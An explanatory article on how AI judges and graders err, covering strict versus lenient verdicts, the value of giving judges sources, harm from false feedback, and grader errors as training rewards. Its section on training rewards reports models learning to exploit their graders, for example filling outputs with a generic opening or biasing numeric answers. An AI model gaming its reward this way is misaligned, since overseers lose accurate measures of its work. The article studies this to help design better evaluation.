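Judges given the same task can err in opposite directions. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) checked 100 verdicts from each of three judges on answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

| Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 15% | 0% |
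| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |

Every error involved units. In its published grading prompt, the team tells the judge that "10" and "$10" are the same answer, but gives no general rule for missing or different units. A one-sentence rule might have prevented most of the errors by both the strict and lenient judges. The choice of judge still didn't seem to affect comparisons between models, because whenever GPT-4o gave one model a higher score than another, Gemma did too.

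A judge's strictness matters more when the scores being compared come from different judges. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems remember long conversations. POLLUX, a judge trained for Russian, graded the Russian version, and DeepSeek-R1 graded the English translation. A linguist then sorted the verdicts that disagreed with human marks. The table includes only errors that changed the final result from right to wrong or the reverse.

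| | POLLUX (Russian) | DeepSeek-R1 (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 37 | 11 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 21 | 36 |
| Net effect on a score over 1,543 questions | −1.0 points | +1.6 points |

If these errors are typical, a system equally good in both languages would score about 2.7 points higher in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.6% in Russian and 82.0% in English, so the judges' errors could account for most of that gap. Shevtsova and colleagues warn against reading too much into such differences. Each judge graded only one language, so it is unclear whether the errors differ because of the judges or the languages.

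Judges can be much more lenient on open-ended work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether the comments were valid. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 92.4% valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

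Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge, with a specificity of 53.5% and a sensitivity of 83.8%. Jain and colleagues also tried a panel of all 14 judges that rejected a comment if at least four judges did. The panel had a specificity of 30.9% and a sensitivity of 95.5%. The following figures apply these rates to 1,000 comments with the same share of valid ones.

| Judge | Invalid comments caught | Valid comments rejected | Precision of penalties | Observed score (true: 92.4%) |
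|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 of 76 | 150 of 924 | 21% | 81.0% |
| Panel, four votes to reject | 23 of 76 | 42 of 924 | 36% | 93.5% |

Gemini caught more of the invalid comments, but the score it gave was 11 points too low because so many of its penalties were mistaken. Although the paper concentrates on leniency, the largest error by any single judge was also due to strictness. The judges' scores for Qwen Coder Plus ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, compared with a true score of 92.8%.

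After the team repaired badly formatted verdicts, the panel's largest error across the six models was 2.8 points. That figure is probably optimistic, because the team picked the four-vote threshold using the same labelled comments. Correcting the scores with estimates of each judge's error rates reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. This correction assumes that a judge makes the same errors on every model's answers, which Li and Fiedler found was false for their judges.

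### Giving the judge the source

Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better information can reduce both. Kumar and colleagues showed this with RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers based on retrieved passages, in which people marked the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in 400 faulty answers and 100 error-free ones.

| What the judge had | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
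|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 65% | 12.4 |
| The answer and a check for self-contradictions | 30% | 4.3 |
| The answer and an unrelated source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The answer and its real source | 91% | 7.5 |

(The test with an unrelated source used a subset of 300 answers, on which the judge found 61% of errors from the answer alone.)

With the self-contradiction check, the judge raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. The unrelated source had the opposite effect. With the real source, the judge found more errors and raised fewer false alarms.

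The size of the improvement in error detection is uncertain, because a language model decided which complaints matched which marked errors. A stricter matching rule gave 95% without the source and 92% with it. The false alarms don't depend on matching, since every complaint about an error-free answer is false. Under RAGTruth's own scoring rule, precision rose for all three judges that Kumar and colleagues tested, and F1 rose from 0.19–0.22 to 0.34–0.48.

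The results for news summaries look more like a change in the judge's threshold for flagging errors. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of faulty sentences and 80% of accurate ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of faulty sentences and 31% of accurate ones, and precision rose from 0.54 to 0.74. Since recall fell, the article might simply have made the judge more lenient.

A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Without the article, the judge passed 20% of accurate sentences and 7% of faulty ones. If its verdicts were at all informative, the sentences it passed had the lowest share of errors. Passing 69% of accurate sentences, as it did with the article, would therefore have meant passing at least 69/20 × 7% = 24% of faulty ones. It would have caught at most 76% of faulty sentences, compared with 84% with the article. This difference agrees with the RAGTruth result, though sampling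 error could account for some of it.

Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint also reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while recall fell by only half a percentage point.

### Acting on false complaints

A false complaint can damage correct work if a system acts on it. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose requirements a program can check. Two open models revised 1,080 of their own responses after receiving different kinds of feedback. Before the revision, the responses met 84% of the 1,664 requirements.

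| Feedback | Satisfied requirements that the revision broke | Requirements passing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to revise | 56 | 87% |
| A judge that hadn't seen the instructions | 331 | 70% |
| A judge that had seen them | 64 | 88% |
| The program's list of actual failures | 13 | 90% |

With feedback from the judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the models fixed 90 requirements, about as many as they fixed without a judge (98). Nearly all the harm came from 331 requirements that the answers met before revision and failed afterwards. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of these, and the other 146 broke as side effects of other edits. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback, the pass rate fell from 85.1% to 68.3%.

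That judge was an extreme case, since it had to guess the instructions. But the pass rate still fell by 8 points when the judge was given the user's basic request without the detailed requirements. Asking for a revision can also do harm without any complaints. On GSM8K, telling a model to revise reduced the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, the worst result of any feedback on that benchmark.

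### Finding faults inside a text

Some judges have to locate a mistake instead of grading the whole answer. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests such judges on 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the judge must identify the first wrong step or confirm that every step is right.

ProcessBench calculates accuracy separately for flawed and flawless solutions, then takes the harmonic mean. A judge that finds a fault in every solution scores zero because it never confirms a flawless one. A judge that is right on 90% of flawed solutions and 50% of flawless ones scores 64%, while one that is right on 70% of each scores 70%. Like balanced accuracy, this score gives both groups equal weight, so it doesn't show what share of the judge's complaints would be justified if nearly all solutions were flawless.

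Whether a penalty is mistaken also depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. Rejecting a solution that has a wrong step but a correct final answer is a mistake only if the final answer is all that counts. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports that people found a wrong step in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers, compared with 3.5% on the easiest of its four problem sets.

OpenAI faced the same trade-off with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and checked whether the critiques mentioned them. Models that invented more bugs were also more likely to catch the real ones. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but many more than human reviewers. People who used CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but they also included more invented problems and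 trivial complaints.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains how a search over possible critiques let the company adjust the balance between missed and invented bugs. It also reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs, partly because CriticGPT's contained fewer trivial complaints and fewer invented problems.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that automated review is necessary because AI systems write more code than people can thoroughly check. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI favoured precision over recall in its later code reviewer to keep developers' trust. Favouring precision can even increase the number of bugs that get fixed. If a reviewer finds 90% of bugs but developers ignore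 half its comments, they fix at most 45%. A reviewer that finds only 60% does better if developers read everything it writes.

ZenML also reports that OpenAI's developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. This figure doesn't measure precision, because a developer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that the reviewer worked much better with access to the whole project than with only the changed lines. As with the news articles, the extra information may have improved the trade-off itself.

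### Correct answers rejected during training

Judges and simpler graders also supply rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, so if all the attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from it.

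Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based grader had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found only one mistake. The precision of the grader's penalties was therefore at most about 61%. Most of the false rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation. (The paper's abstract describes the 38.5% as a share of all answers, but it is a share of the rejected ones.)

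Early in a training run with eight attempts per problem, the grader rejected every attempt on 50% of problems, though only 35% had no correct attempt. The model could have learned from the other 15% but didn't. Hard problems are especially vulnerable because they may have only one correct attempt, and if the grader rejects it, the model learns nothing from that problem. If two attempts are correct and the grader rejects one, training makes the rejected one less likely. The narrow coding tests in SWE-bench Verified would have the same effect if developers used them for training.

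Xu and colleagues address this with a small language model that rechecks rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting the false rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46.

Random errors seem to do less harm. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a faulty reward with the same two error rates used for judges. If the errors are random, the average reward is higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one by Youden's J. Training therefore tends to slow as J falls, and it stops working when J reaches zero.

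*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates when training models to code. The table shows the highest average reward each model reached on the unit tests.

| Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Highest average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.892 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.896 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.878 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.781 |

Rejecting half of all correct solutions at random made almost no difference. Most of these figures come from a single run, and the paper cautions that they don't show that one type of error is generally more important to avoid than the other. Xu and colleagues' result probably differs because their grader's errors were systematic. A correct solution rejected at random has another chance on the next attempt, but a grader that can't parse a notation rejects it every time.

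False acceptances can do much more damage if the model learns to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept replies with a generic opening. After training, 94.26% of the model's outputs had become "Thought Process:". A low error rate at the start doesn't rule this out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with graders that accepted numbers near the correct answer. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the answer initially made fewer false acceptances than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

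This also makes it risky to recheck rejections with a language model. The recheck can restore correct answers that a rule wrongly rejected, but it may introduce errors that the model in training can exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that accepted a reply that was just a colon. Anyone who adds such a check should keep testing it on the model's latest outputs, which change during training.

### Choosing and reporting a threshold

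The best threshold depends on what each error costs.

| Use of the judge | Cost of penalising correct content | Cost of missing wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Good systems lose points, some perhaps more than others because of how they phrase answers | Weak systems gain points |
| Checking facts | People or programs waste time or change accurate text | Readers see a false statement |
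| Safety screening | Harmless replies need review, or users don't receive them | A harmful reply may reach a user |
| Training | The model learns more slowly or avoids valid forms of an answer | The model may learn to exploit the judge |

Let r be the cost of missing one wrong answer, measured in false rejections. If an answer is wrong with probability w, accepting it has an expected cost of r × w, and rejecting it costs 1 − w. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

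w > 1 / (1 + r).

If missing a mistake is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the judge should reject any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This rule requires the judge's probabilities to be accurate, which can be tested on labelled answers.

Without reliable probabilities, one can compare the total loss at a few settings. Of the three invented settings at the start, the lenient one has the lowest total loss when r is below 1.8, and the strict one does when r is above about 13. If the system were right only half the time, the strict setting would have the lowest total loss at an r as low as 1.5. A threshold that suits a weak system can therefore be too strict for a more accurate successor.

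In Collot and colleagues' safety example, judge A caught 16 more violations than judge B and raised 64 more false alarms. Judge A is the better choice if missing a violation is worse than raising four false alarms. That is surely true of serious violations, but it may not be true of mild breaches of style rules.

Models are best ranked by a judge with a high ratio of J to the standard deviation of a single verdict, as in the earlier comparison of judges A and B. When systems are right about 90% of the time, this ratio is 2.56 for the lenient setting, 2.49 for the middle one and 1.94 for the strict one. When they are right half the time, the ratios are 1.44, 1.70 and 1.65. Strictness therefore becomes a disadvantage as systems improve, because false rejections add noise. The threshold should still be the same for every system in a comparison, since changing it would change their scores.

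Researchers should choose the threshold on one set of labelled answers and measure the error rates on another, to avoid the optimism in Jain and colleagues' panel result. They should report the threshold, q1 and q0 with their intervals, and the precision of penalties. That precision should be calculated at the accuracy of the systems being graded, because precision measured on a balanced test set will be too high for a strong system.

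Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. With the middle setting and a system that is right 90% of the time, reading 100 randomly chosen rejections would be enough to estimate precision to within about 9 points. Reading 100 accepted answers would find only about one missed mistake, and finding ten would require reading around 865. Testing the judge on answers with deliberately inserted errors can help measure recall.
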